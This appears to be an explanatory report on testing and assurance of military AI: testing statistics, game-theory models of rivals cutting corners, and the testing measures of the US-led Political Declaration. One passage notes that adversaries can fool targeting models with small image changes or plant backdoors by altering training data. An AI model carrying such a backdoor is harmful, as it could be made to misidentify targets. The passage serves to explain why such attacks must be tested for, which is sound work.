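# International commitments on testing and assurance of military AI, and whether they can stop rivals from cutting corners

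## What does it mean to test and assure military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, manage supplies, steer uncrewed vehicles and recommend targets. When this software fails it can kill the wrong people, so militaries test it before they deploy it. But testing takes time and money, and a government that fears a rival is moving faster has a reason to test less. Since 2023 many governments have made public but legally non-binding promises about military AI, some of which cover testing. Whether these promises can restrain rivals depends partly on what testing involves and how much is enough.

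### The terms

Testing and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it works safely and as intended. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Software that finds every tracked vehicle in a photograph may match its specification and still be useless to a gunner who has to tell enemy vehicles from friendly ones. Militaries often abbreviate all of this work as TEVV.

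Assurance is the evidence and argument, maintained over a system's life, that justify trusting it for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work with it, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risks. This allows for some risk and excludes any use outside that scope. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, adds a rule of thumb that a team that has found no evidence against its system probably has not looked hard enough.

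Before a state adopts a weapon, its lawyers conduct a separate legal review to assess whether using it would break international law. They need test results to do this, because they cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it mistakes one for the other.

### One system, from laboratory to update

In an invented example, a drone films the ground and an image-recognition model picks out objects that look like armoured vehicles. An officer sees each one boxed on a screen as a proposed target and decides whether to strike. Because the officer makes that decision, this is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives commanders information or recommendations but does not carry out the action itself. The steps below follow two rulebooks, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) and the British Ministry of Defence's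 *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

In the laboratory, developers train the model on thousands of labelled images and then score it on images it has not seen. Dstl compares testing without separate data to giving a student the answers along with the exam paper. The US rules call for a further, independent set that the developers never see. This set shares no images with the others, represents real operations, and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

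Accuracy scores can be misleading when most test images contain no target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show an armoured vehicle, and the model flags 90 images, 81 of them correctly. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 90 per cent, and its recall (the share of real vehicles it finds) is 81 per cent. Its accuracy over all the images is 97.2 per cent, but a model that never flagged anything would still be 90 per cent accurate. The nine wrong flags might be tractors or ambulances. Test scores can't determine how many such errors are tolerable, so commanders and lawyers have to decide.

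Testers then run a field trial, because technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, as analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warn (CNAS, 2025). They put the model on the drone itself, perhaps in a compressed version that fits the onboard computer, and give it to real operators. Under the US rules, they measure how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle, and they check whether operators can predict what it will do and notice when it misbehaves. Tests on a library of images would not reveal that an officer approves every box within two seconds, too quickly to be much of a safeguard. Testers also attack the system, for instance by tampering with its training data or trying to deceive the finished model. They use simulation for rare or dangerous situations, but someone then has to show that the simulation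 resembles real conditions.

Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers bring the evidence together in a structured argument, called an assurance case, which the people responsible for the system accept or send back at set approval gates. They approve the system for a particular scope, which the British rules call the operational design domain. For the drone, this might be daylight, open country, one type of camera and a maximum altitude.

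After fielding, staff monitor both the surroundings and the model's performance. Suppose the drone's model was trained on summer footage and it now snows. The images no longer resemble the training data, so the model makes more mistakes identifying vehicles. The US rules require testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Meanwhile, the developers retrain the model on winter images. The Ministry of Defence insists on testing old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the updated model may recognise vehicles in snow but become worse at recognising them in a summer field. Until someone runs those tests, the approval is based on evidence about the model the drone used before.

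Even these two close allies use different words for the same steps. British "verification data", which a separate team holds back for an independent check, corresponds roughly to the American "independent test dataset". The American "validation dataset" is for tuning a model and has little to do with validation as defined above. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argue for a common vocabulary across services, agencies and countries. Two states can likewise endorse an international text that asks for "rigorous testing" and mean quite different amounts of work.

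### Why learned software is harder to test

In older software, programmers wrote the rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes rule-based AI as "just software" for testing purposes and says standard methods work on it. A machine-learning model instead derives its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes a line of code that defines a tank. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of internal numbers, most with no plain meaning, so an engineer cannot trace a requirement to the part of the program that meets it. Training twice on the same images can even produce two different models. The Department of Defense concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that testers can generalise less from any particular result.

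Developers also learn less from a failed test of an AI model than from a failed test of ordinary code, where they can usually find the faulty line. When a vision model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the remedy might be more pictures of buses, a different training method or a narrower approved use, and the team can find out which works only by trying them and testing again.

Real conditions also differ from the test set, as they do for self-driving cars. But a car company can collect data on the roads where its cars will drive, while a military must prepare for a war that has not happened, in places it may not be able to film, against equipment it may have seen only in public displays. Kapusta and colleagues note that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect, so they may be unable to complete a sufficient evaluation.

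An enemy makes this worse because, unlike the weather an airliner flies through, it adapts to the system's design. An opposing army will look for whatever paint, netting or decoy makes a targeting model fail. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can produce a wrong answer, and Dstl warns that altering a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker change the model's behaviour. Good average scores are weak evidence that a model will perform well against an attacker who chooses its inputs.

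Finally, test results go out of date when a system is updated. Dstl advises re-testing after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Modern software teams release new versions continually, and the Ministry of Defence notes that they often plan and code one release while still testing an earlier one. This is sensible for a shopping website, but for a system that proposes targets, it means the test evidence can permanently lag behind the current version.

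### How many clean runs are enough?

Some arithmetic shows why all this is costly. Suppose a system fails at a true rate $p$, and testers run it $n$ times. If the runs are independent, the chance that every one of them is clean is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which for small } p \text{ gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

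So after $n$ runs without a failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators use it to work out how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. To show a failure rate under 1 in 100, the drone's testers need about 300 clean runs, and to show one under 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests for harmful outputs from AI models, gives more precise figures for the 1 in 1,000 rate: about 2,995 runs for 95 per cent confidence and about 4,603 for 99 per cent. Smaller tests prove little, because a system that fails once in 1,000 runs still has a 73 per cent chance of completing 313 runs without a failure.

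The 3,000 runs cover only one set of conditions. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients grouped by age and sex, but each subgroup needs its own count. If the drone must work over desert, farmland and towns, by day and by night, in clear and in bad weather, there are twelve combinations, which require about 36,000 clean runs. Spreading 3,000 runs evenly would leave 250 for each combination, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 83. A substantial update may mean starting the count again.

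Even a good system may not produce a clean record. If the drone's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate the standard allows, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Testers who expect a few failures need more runs, and the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives roughly 7,700 for this case.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, that the chance of failure is the same each time, and that the test conditions resemble real use. Engineers have long made similar assumptions when certifying mechanical and electrical parts, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies them to software that sorts things into two classes. All three are hard to meet with military AI. Three thousand frames from one flight over one column of trucks are closer to one run than to 3,000, because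 whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Existing test cases often do not match the mix of conditions that a system will meet in service. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a nuclear plant's safety system and found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Their method builds doubt about the assumption into the estimate.

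Testers can also use the results so far to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a procedure in which testers keep updating an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure, and stop once that bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, this procedure also relies on independent runs drawn from a fixed set of conditions, but an enemy who studies the system will change those conditions. The rule of three is therefore best treated as a minimum. A 1-in-1,000 claim needs at least about 3,000 clean runs, as well as attack testing.

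Costs like these make it tempting to stop testing early. Corner-cutting means fielding a system with less testing or review than its own developer would require if no rival were pressing. A state cuts corners if it wanted 3,000 runs for the drone but settled for 1,000 because a neighbour had just unveiled a similar one. Its evidence then supports a failure rate below 1 in 333 instead of 1 in 1,000, though the drone looks the same from outside. A state that tests a logistics planner lightly because little can go wrong is not cutting corners. Delaying a useful system may also lead to deaths, and Kapusta and colleagues themselves write that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it has historically managed to remain competitive.

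### What kind of promise?

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, usually after each has ratified it. A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty. States endorse it without ratifying it, and a state that breaks it risks its reputation and perhaps some goodwill. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as sharing information or reporting incidents, that makes a rival less fearful or less likely to misread a state's actions. The term describes a step's purpose rather than its legal force, so the categories overlap. For example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a political commitment in which European and North American states promised one another advance notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Unlike notice of manoeuvres, a promise to test one's own weapons carefully does not by itself give the other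 side anything to observe.

The main texts on military AI, none of which is a treaty, are the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy ("the Declaration"), in its November 2023 version; the outcome documents of the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026; and the Lima statement of 16 November 2024. In the Lima statement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations has held its own talks alongside the REAIM summits.

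## Why might rivals lower their standards together, and when could a promise stop them?

Testing is slow and expensive, and a political commitment to test has no legal force, so a government may doubt that its rivals will do it. If rivals each cut corners because they see or fear that the others are doing so, the result is a mutual lowering of standards.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a similar problem at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. He said governments want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. He called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise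 alone can't solve this, because a player who believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own. But military testing may not have this structure.

### The race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument an early mathematical form. It models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but part of the mechanism also applies to armies testing weapons.

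In their model, each of $n$ teams has a random level of capability between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $q$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $q$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, $1-e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

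Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Taking a win from a rival is worth $qe$, because with probability $q$ the AI works and the team gets 1 instead of $1-e$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by $\varepsilon$. The teams settle where the gain and the loss balance and nobody can do better by changing course alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

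$$\frac{qe}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad\text{(or 1, if this comes to more than 1)}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and enmity $e = 1$, two teams settle on a precaution level of $q = 1/2$, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams settle on $q = 1/5$, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. Although no team in the model wants a disaster, Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, until the teams reach an equilibrium that may be very dangerous. They suggest that teams that trust one another more could agree to move away from it.

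They also found that information about capability can make disaster more likely. Take two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, so that capability counts for more. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. A leader who can see a close second takes more risks to stay in front. A state that shows off how good its systems are may therefore speed up a close race. The model does not cover telling a rival how carefully one tests, which is the kind of openness a promise about testing would need.

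Military testing differs from this race in other ways. In the model, one team wins a single prize, and a disaster hurts every team equally. Armed forces field many systems over decades, and the contest continues even if a drone mistakes tractors for tanks. Such a failure also hurts some people much more than others.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) worries that militaries that believe they are in a race may skip tests to field systems first, which he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. He places this within the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond. Standards can fall this way even if neither side wants an unsafe system and both are wrong about what the other is doing. Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race, because scholars usually reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military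 spending, and one estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he preferred the term "adoption competition".

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 US service members. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, so slow bureaucracies can evidently still rush testing.

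These cases show that a military will cut testing under pressure, but in the V-22's case the pressure came from Washington. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Neither case involves a military that tested less because a rival had, so the claim that a rival would create the same pressure as a budget deadline is an inference. It is a reasonable one, and Scharre notes that competition may have played a part in accidents with self-driving cars.

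### Self-interest and the cost of delay

A badly tested weapon usually fails its own users first. An army whose drones cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones will waste missiles and may kill its own soldiers, so it has good reason to test its drones regardless of what its rivals do. Scharre accepts much of this. He writes that militaries want systems they can trust, and that their specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent.

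Others go further and argue that cutting safeguards to win a race is self-defeating. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper on AI risk thresholds, makes this case about US military AI, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes it about AI regulation generally. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. If the same is true of testing, a promise to test would commit states only to what they would choose anyway.

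Self-interest may not be enough to make states test their systems properly. Armed forces tolerate many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, by Scharre's count, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the force. Officials also can't accurately weigh the harm from failures before they test, because testing is how they learn how often a system fails. And some of the harm falls on other people. If a drone flags an ambulance in a foreign town as a target and an officer approves the strike, the victims are not citizens of the state that skipped the test. If a malfunction looks to a rival like an attack, both countries are in danger, but the state deciding how much to test may consider only the danger to itself.

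Another objection is that delay is also dangerous. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame. Lawfare, a national security law publication, reports that he has also written that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between humans and AI.

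He is right that waiting can do harm. Suppose drones attack a base every night, and software that helps its defenders aim has passed a third of its planned tests. The commander may save lives by using it now. This would be corner-cutting as defined earlier, because pressure from an enemy shortened the testing, but it might also be the right decision. A country that looks weak may also invite a war that a faster programme would have deterred. The argument for haste is strongest when an attack is under way and the software replaces something worse. In peacetime the benefit is more speculative, and some of it disappears if the rival reasons the same way, because both then field poorly tested systems at about the same time and neither gains a lead.

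So the two sides disagree mostly about quantities, such as how badly a poorly tested system hurts the state that fields it and how much a state loses by falling behind. A small game shows how the answer depends on them.

### An illustration with two states

The numbers in this example are invented. States A and B are each about to field a similar system, and each either tests it fully or cuts corners. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead. If only one cuts corners, it fields first and gains $a = 3$, while its rival loses $b = 6$. The loss is larger than the gain because we assume governments fear falling behind more than they value being ahead. Each state that cuts corners also loses $d$ from failures of its own system and adds $s = 2$ of escalation risk for both states, since a malfunction could start a fight that neither wanted.

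If both test, each gets 0. If only one cuts corners, it gets $3 - d - 2 = 1 - d$, and its rival gets $-6 - 2 = -8$. If both cut corners, neither gets ahead, both suffer failures, and each faces twice the escalation risk, so each gets $-d - 4$. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

When failures cost the cutter little ($d = 0.5$):

| | B tests | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −8, 0.5 |
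| **A cuts corners** | 0.5, −8 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B tests, A gets 0.5 by cutting corners and 0 by testing. If B cuts corners, A gets −4.5 by doing the same and −8 by testing. A does better by cutting corners either way, and so does B, so both get −4.5 when they could have had 0 by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper, reaches a similar result by assuming that governments value their capability relative to a rival's, so a government that pauses for safety loses if its rival carries on. A promise alone fails here even if both governments make it sincerely and believe each other, because each still gains 0.5 by breaking it.

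When failures cost more ($d = 2$):

| | B tests | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −8, −1 |
| **A cuts corners** | −1, −8 | −6, −6 |

Now A prefers to test if B tests, since 0 beats −1, but still prefers to cut if B cuts, since −6 beats −8. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead. *GT-HarmBench*, a 2026 test of AI models on strategic dilemmas, classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. Wagman (2026) describes a similar condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

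If A puts the chance that B will test at $p$, it expects $-8(1-p)$ from testing and $-p - 6(1-p)$ from cutting corners, so testing is at least as good when $p$ is two-thirds or more. A promise from B could give A that confidence, but only if A has some reason to believe it. B prefers A to test whatever B itself intends to do. If B plans to cut corners, for example, it gets −1 when A tests and −6 when A cuts corners too. A state that means to cheat therefore has a reason to make the same promise as one that means to comply.

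What governments say about each other therefore matters to some extent. Scharre reports that the US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created, expected Russia and China to field AI systems less rigorously tested than comparable American ones. In the $d = 2$ game, a government confident of that forecast would cut corners too. The commission instead advised better testing at home and more effort to persuade others to test, which makes sense if it thought failures would be very damaging or its rivals could be persuaded. Scharre recommends that states avoid talk of an arms race and send what he calls costly signals, such as spending on safety research and test facilities, which a state planning to skip its tests would have little reason to fund.

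When failures are very expensive ($d = 5$):

| | B tests | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −8, −4 |
| **A cuts corners** | −4, −8 | −9, −9 |

In this case, each state is better off testing, whatever its rival does. Falling behind is still harmful, but fielding a system that fails is worse, so neither state needs a promise. The argument from self-interest assumes that states are in this situation.

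A state gains by cutting corners against a rival that tests when $d$ is below $a - s$, which is 1, and against a rival that also cuts when $d$ is below $b - s$, which is 4. Belief in the rival's promise therefore matters when $d$ is between 1 and 4, and that range widens as the fear of falling behind grows relative to the appeal of being ahead. A higher escalation risk lowers both thresholds. If $s$ were 3 instead of 2, a state with $d = 0.5$ would lose by cutting against a rival that tests, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Governments are easier to bring to an agreement once they believe accidents could drag them into war, even if the weapons haven't changed.

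Real systems probably fall on both sides of these points. Flight software that crashes a country's own jets has a high $d$. Targeting software whose mistakes mostly kill foreign civilians may have a low one, at least for a government that faces little pressure from courts or the press. A single international text on "military AI" covers both, but it has to change states' behavior most for the systems whose failures harm outsiders. Rivals may also have different values of $d$. If B's is only 0.5, B will cut corners. A, with $d = 2$, will expect this and cut corners too, although it would have tested alongside a more cautious rival.

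### When the game repeats

States field systems year after year, so a state tempted to cheat has to consider what its rival will do later. Suppose the $d = 0.5$ game repeats, and each state tests until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which both cut corners permanently. If discovery takes $k$ periods, the cheating state gets 0.5 in each of those periods and −4.5 in every later one. It would have got 0 in every period if it had kept its promise.

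Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low for an impatient government, or for one that expects to lose office or go to war before the consequences arrive. Restraint holds if the gains from cheating are no larger than the later losses:

$$0.5\,(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{k-1}) \;\le\; 4.5\,(\delta^{k} + \delta^{k+1} + \dots)$$

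Multiplying both sides by $1 - \delta$ gives $0.5(1 - \delta^k) \le 4.5\,\delta^k$, which simplifies to

$$\delta^{k} \ge 0.1$$

A government will keep its promise only if it values a payoff received when the punishment starts at least a tenth as much as the same payoff today. With $\delta = 0.9$, it will keep its promise even if discovery takes 21 periods, but with $\delta = 0.5$, only if discovery takes three or fewer. If nobody ever discovers the cheating, the government gains by cheating, however patient it is.

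The formula makes restraint look easy, partly because the invented losses are nine times the gains. It also assumes that any violation a state detects is real, when a mistaken accusation could end cooperation just as permanently. And it treats each period's advantage as temporary, but if a few years of secret corner-cutting won a lasting lead, punishment would come too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race.

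Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds that worry into a model of a US-China pause in developing the most advanced AI. For cooperation to last, each side needs enough time to respond to a secret advance, and monitoring must not cost either side more than it gains from cooperating. The time to respond shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. In his example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it is impossible from the start if monitoring costs twice as much. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and concern a halt to development, so they are weak evidence of how long a promise to test would last. They do show that the cost of monitoring can strongly affect whether rivals cooperate and for how long.

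Repeating the game makes restraint possible but doesn't make it likely, because mutual corner-cutting remains stable if each side expects it, as mutual racing does in Gan's model. Repetition can also do harm. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a US-China race for AI with broadly human-like abilities, in which the countries can sabotage each other. Repeating this game sharpened the rivalry, and conditions for cooperation appeared only once Root added growing risks that both countries shared. The prize in this race is far larger than a better drone, so the result is a warning more about the most advanced systems than about routine ones.

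*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, a 2021 paper on competing developers, is more encouraging. In its model of a short race, voluntary pledges led to good outcomes across the scenarios considered, as long as peers or an institution punished those who broke them. States have no court that could reliably punish a great power. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on checking claims about AI, they generally enforce arms control by reciprocity. The usual penalty for breaking a promise is therefore that the other side breaks its own.

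### Four questions to ask of any promise

We can therefore ask of any text that calls on states to test their military AI whether it defines the conduct it asks for, whether the rivals belong to it, whether they can see a breach, and whether it binds anyone domestically. The first three questions resemble conditions for successful arms control in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*: a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, few states whose participation is necessary, and some means of checking on the others. Its remaining condition is that the weapon seems more horrible than useful, and Scharre and Lamberth (2022) similarly weigh military value against perceived horror. A promise about testing leaves states free to keep the weapon, so it should be easier to accept than a ban.

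In the game, testing and cutting corners are distinct choices, but a commitment that asks only for "rigorous" testing doesn't specify where one ends and the other begins. A government that stopped testing early could claim to have complied, and its rival would struggle to prove otherwise even with the complete test records. A definition could be useful without setting a number if it required an independent team, trials under realistic conditions or a written decision by a named official, because others could later check whether the requirement had been met.

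Who joins a commitment matters because the pressure to cut corners comes from particular rivals. Allies that promise one another to test may trust each other's equipment more, but they have no less to fear from a country outside the group. Scharre and Lamberth write in a report for CNAS that arms control is the exception among competing states, and that coordination and trust are hardest to achieve in the intense rivalries that need them most. They add that states sometimes restrain themselves by tacit agreement, so a country that hasn't signed may still follow a standard.

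Whether rivals can see a breach determines $k$, and repetition achieves nothing if there is no prospect of discovery. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of AI commitments with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, points out that inspectors of nuclear arms can rely on physical measurements that AI systems do not offer. Skipped tests are even harder to detect in photographs than a hidden missile.

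Rules at home matter because a state's decisions are made by individuals with their own incentives. The V-22's managers had a funding deadline, and other people were aboard the aircraft. A law or standing order that forbids fielding a system without a complete test record, and that can end the career of an official who signs anyway, gives the person making the decision a much stronger reason not to cut corners. In the game, this raises $d$. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where a promise can work if it is believed, and raising it to 5 would make the state's best choice the same whatever its rival does. A state can adopt such a rule without anyone else's agreement, and publishing it gives rivals better evidence of its intentions than a speech would. But a government that can issue such an order can usually withdraw it, and it is most likely to want to when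 it thinks it is falling behind.

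## What does the US-led Political Declaration ask on testing and review?

The November 2023 version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long and contains a preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a note on definitions. Each measure sets out what "States should" do. In the commitments, endorsing states promise that they "will" implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI. But American officials describe the measures as guidelines, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a report for the Pentagon's news service.

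The Declaration's scope is very wide. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" means weapons, decision-support systems, intelligence tools and even payroll and recruitment software. Their measure-by-measure commentary is unofficial, but Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser, was not involved.

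### The measures that bear on testing

Testers need to know what a system is for. Under measure H, states should give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and design it to fulfil them. For the drone in the earlier example, the operational design domain would define those uses. Each state writes its own definitions, as broadly or narrowly as it likes, and need not publish them.

Under measure I, states should then subject the system's safety, security and effectiveness to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating itself, they should also check, through monitoring or a similar process, that its critical safety features have not degraded. The measure sets no maximum failure rate, lists no tests and does not require an independent tester. Steene and Jenks explain the words "appropriate" and "rigorous"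 by the differences in risk between systems, so that testing becomes more rigorous as the consequences of failure become more serious. This is sensible for a text that covers both payroll and targeting software, but each government still has to decide how rigorously to test either.

Measure J says states should have "appropriate safeguards" for failures that still occur, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. An off switch is only one example, and a safeguard may be fully automatic. Steene and Jenks describe space rocket software that monitors the flight and triggers self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

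Under Measure F, a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by" the state's own relevant defence personnel. This gives an army some leverage over a contractor that wants to keep its training data secret. Foreign governments gain nothing from it, and Steene and Jenks write that the drafters did not intend anyone outside a state's defence establishment to do the auditing.

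Under measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. The measure defines neither "senior" nor "high-consequence", and oversight could mean anything from a formal veto to an annual briefing. Nor does it require a named official to sign a written decision before fielding, which the state's auditors or legislature could later check.

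Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI consistently with their obligations under international law. Legal review is again only an example, and Steene and Jenks mention training and procedures for reporting violations as other steps that could count. A state could therefore endorse the Declaration and cite the training it gives its soldiers, without ever reviewing a system.

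Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement these measures. The Declaration sets no reporting format or deadline and creates no secretariat, inspectors or complaints procedure, so a minister's speech or a link to an existing policy might be enough. The Helsinki Final Act was more specific, fixing the number of troops above which a state had to notify its neighbours of a manoeuvre.

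### What would count as a breach of measure I?

Suppose an endorsing state fields the drone's recognition model for use by day and by night but has tested it only by day. The state has breached measure I, because it has not tested the model for part of its stated use. Fielding the version retrained for snow without testing it is also a breach, because the measure covers the system's whole life. A state that never tried to deceive the model in testing would also struggle to show that it had complied, because the measure covers security as well as safety and effectiveness.

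The second half of measure I covers the monitoring of models that update themselves. The drone's model might, for example, retrain itself every night on the day's footage, with a filter that engineers added to stop it from drawing a box around any vehicle marked with a red cross. If nobody checks after an update that the filter still works, the state has not followed this part of the measure.

In each of these cases the state left something out entirely. A breach is much harder to show when a state did some testing but too little. One example is the state that wanted 3,000 clean runs but settled for 1,000 because its neighbour had unveiled a similar drone. A model that fails once in 500 runs, twice as often as the state's own standard allows, has about a 14 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, but only about a 0.25 per cent chance of completing 3,000. A government could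 still call the shorter test rigorous without obvious dishonesty, because 1,000 runs sounds like a lot.

Whether this state has broken its promise depends on what it may consider when deciding how much testing is appropriate. On Steene and Jenks's reading, the appropriate amount depends on the consequences of a failure, which did not change when the neighbour unveiled its drone. So if 3,000 runs were appropriate the week before, they still are. Measure I would then rule out corner-cutting, at least in principle.

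A government under pressure would probably reply that the danger of not having the drone also counts, and the text does not rule this out. Steene and Jenks provide some support for this argument. In discussing measure E, under which personnel should exercise "appropriate care", they quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy that combines reducing risk with developing AI at the pace the department needs. If the need for speed can affect what counts as appropriate care, it can presumably affect what counts as appropriate testing.

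The history of the V-22 aircraft, which was not an AI system, suggests how such a dispute might go. Under wording like that of measure I, its managers could have argued that their tests were appropriate given the schedule, though few would have accepted this after the fatal crash. The measure may therefore be more useful to an inquiry after an accident than to an engineer trying to prevent one. A foreign government would find it even harder to use, because it would need the test records, and measure F does not require a state to show them to anyone but its own personnel.

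### Legal review

Measure B refers to a practice that is already a legal obligation for most states. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including China, Russia, Britain and France. China therefore has a treaty duty to review new weapons, even though it has not endorsed the Declaration. The United States, which wrote the Declaration, has no such treaty duty because it signed the protocol but never ratified it. India and Israel are also outside the protocol. The US military has reviewed new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons,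 whether or not it has joined the protocol, because it cannot otherwise know that it will use them lawfully, but this is disputed.

Few states are known to conduct these reviews, and estimates usually put the number with a regular procedure at around twenty. Others may review weapons without announcing it, or may rely on the country that sold them the weapon. It is hard to tell how many do, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews and no international body collects them.

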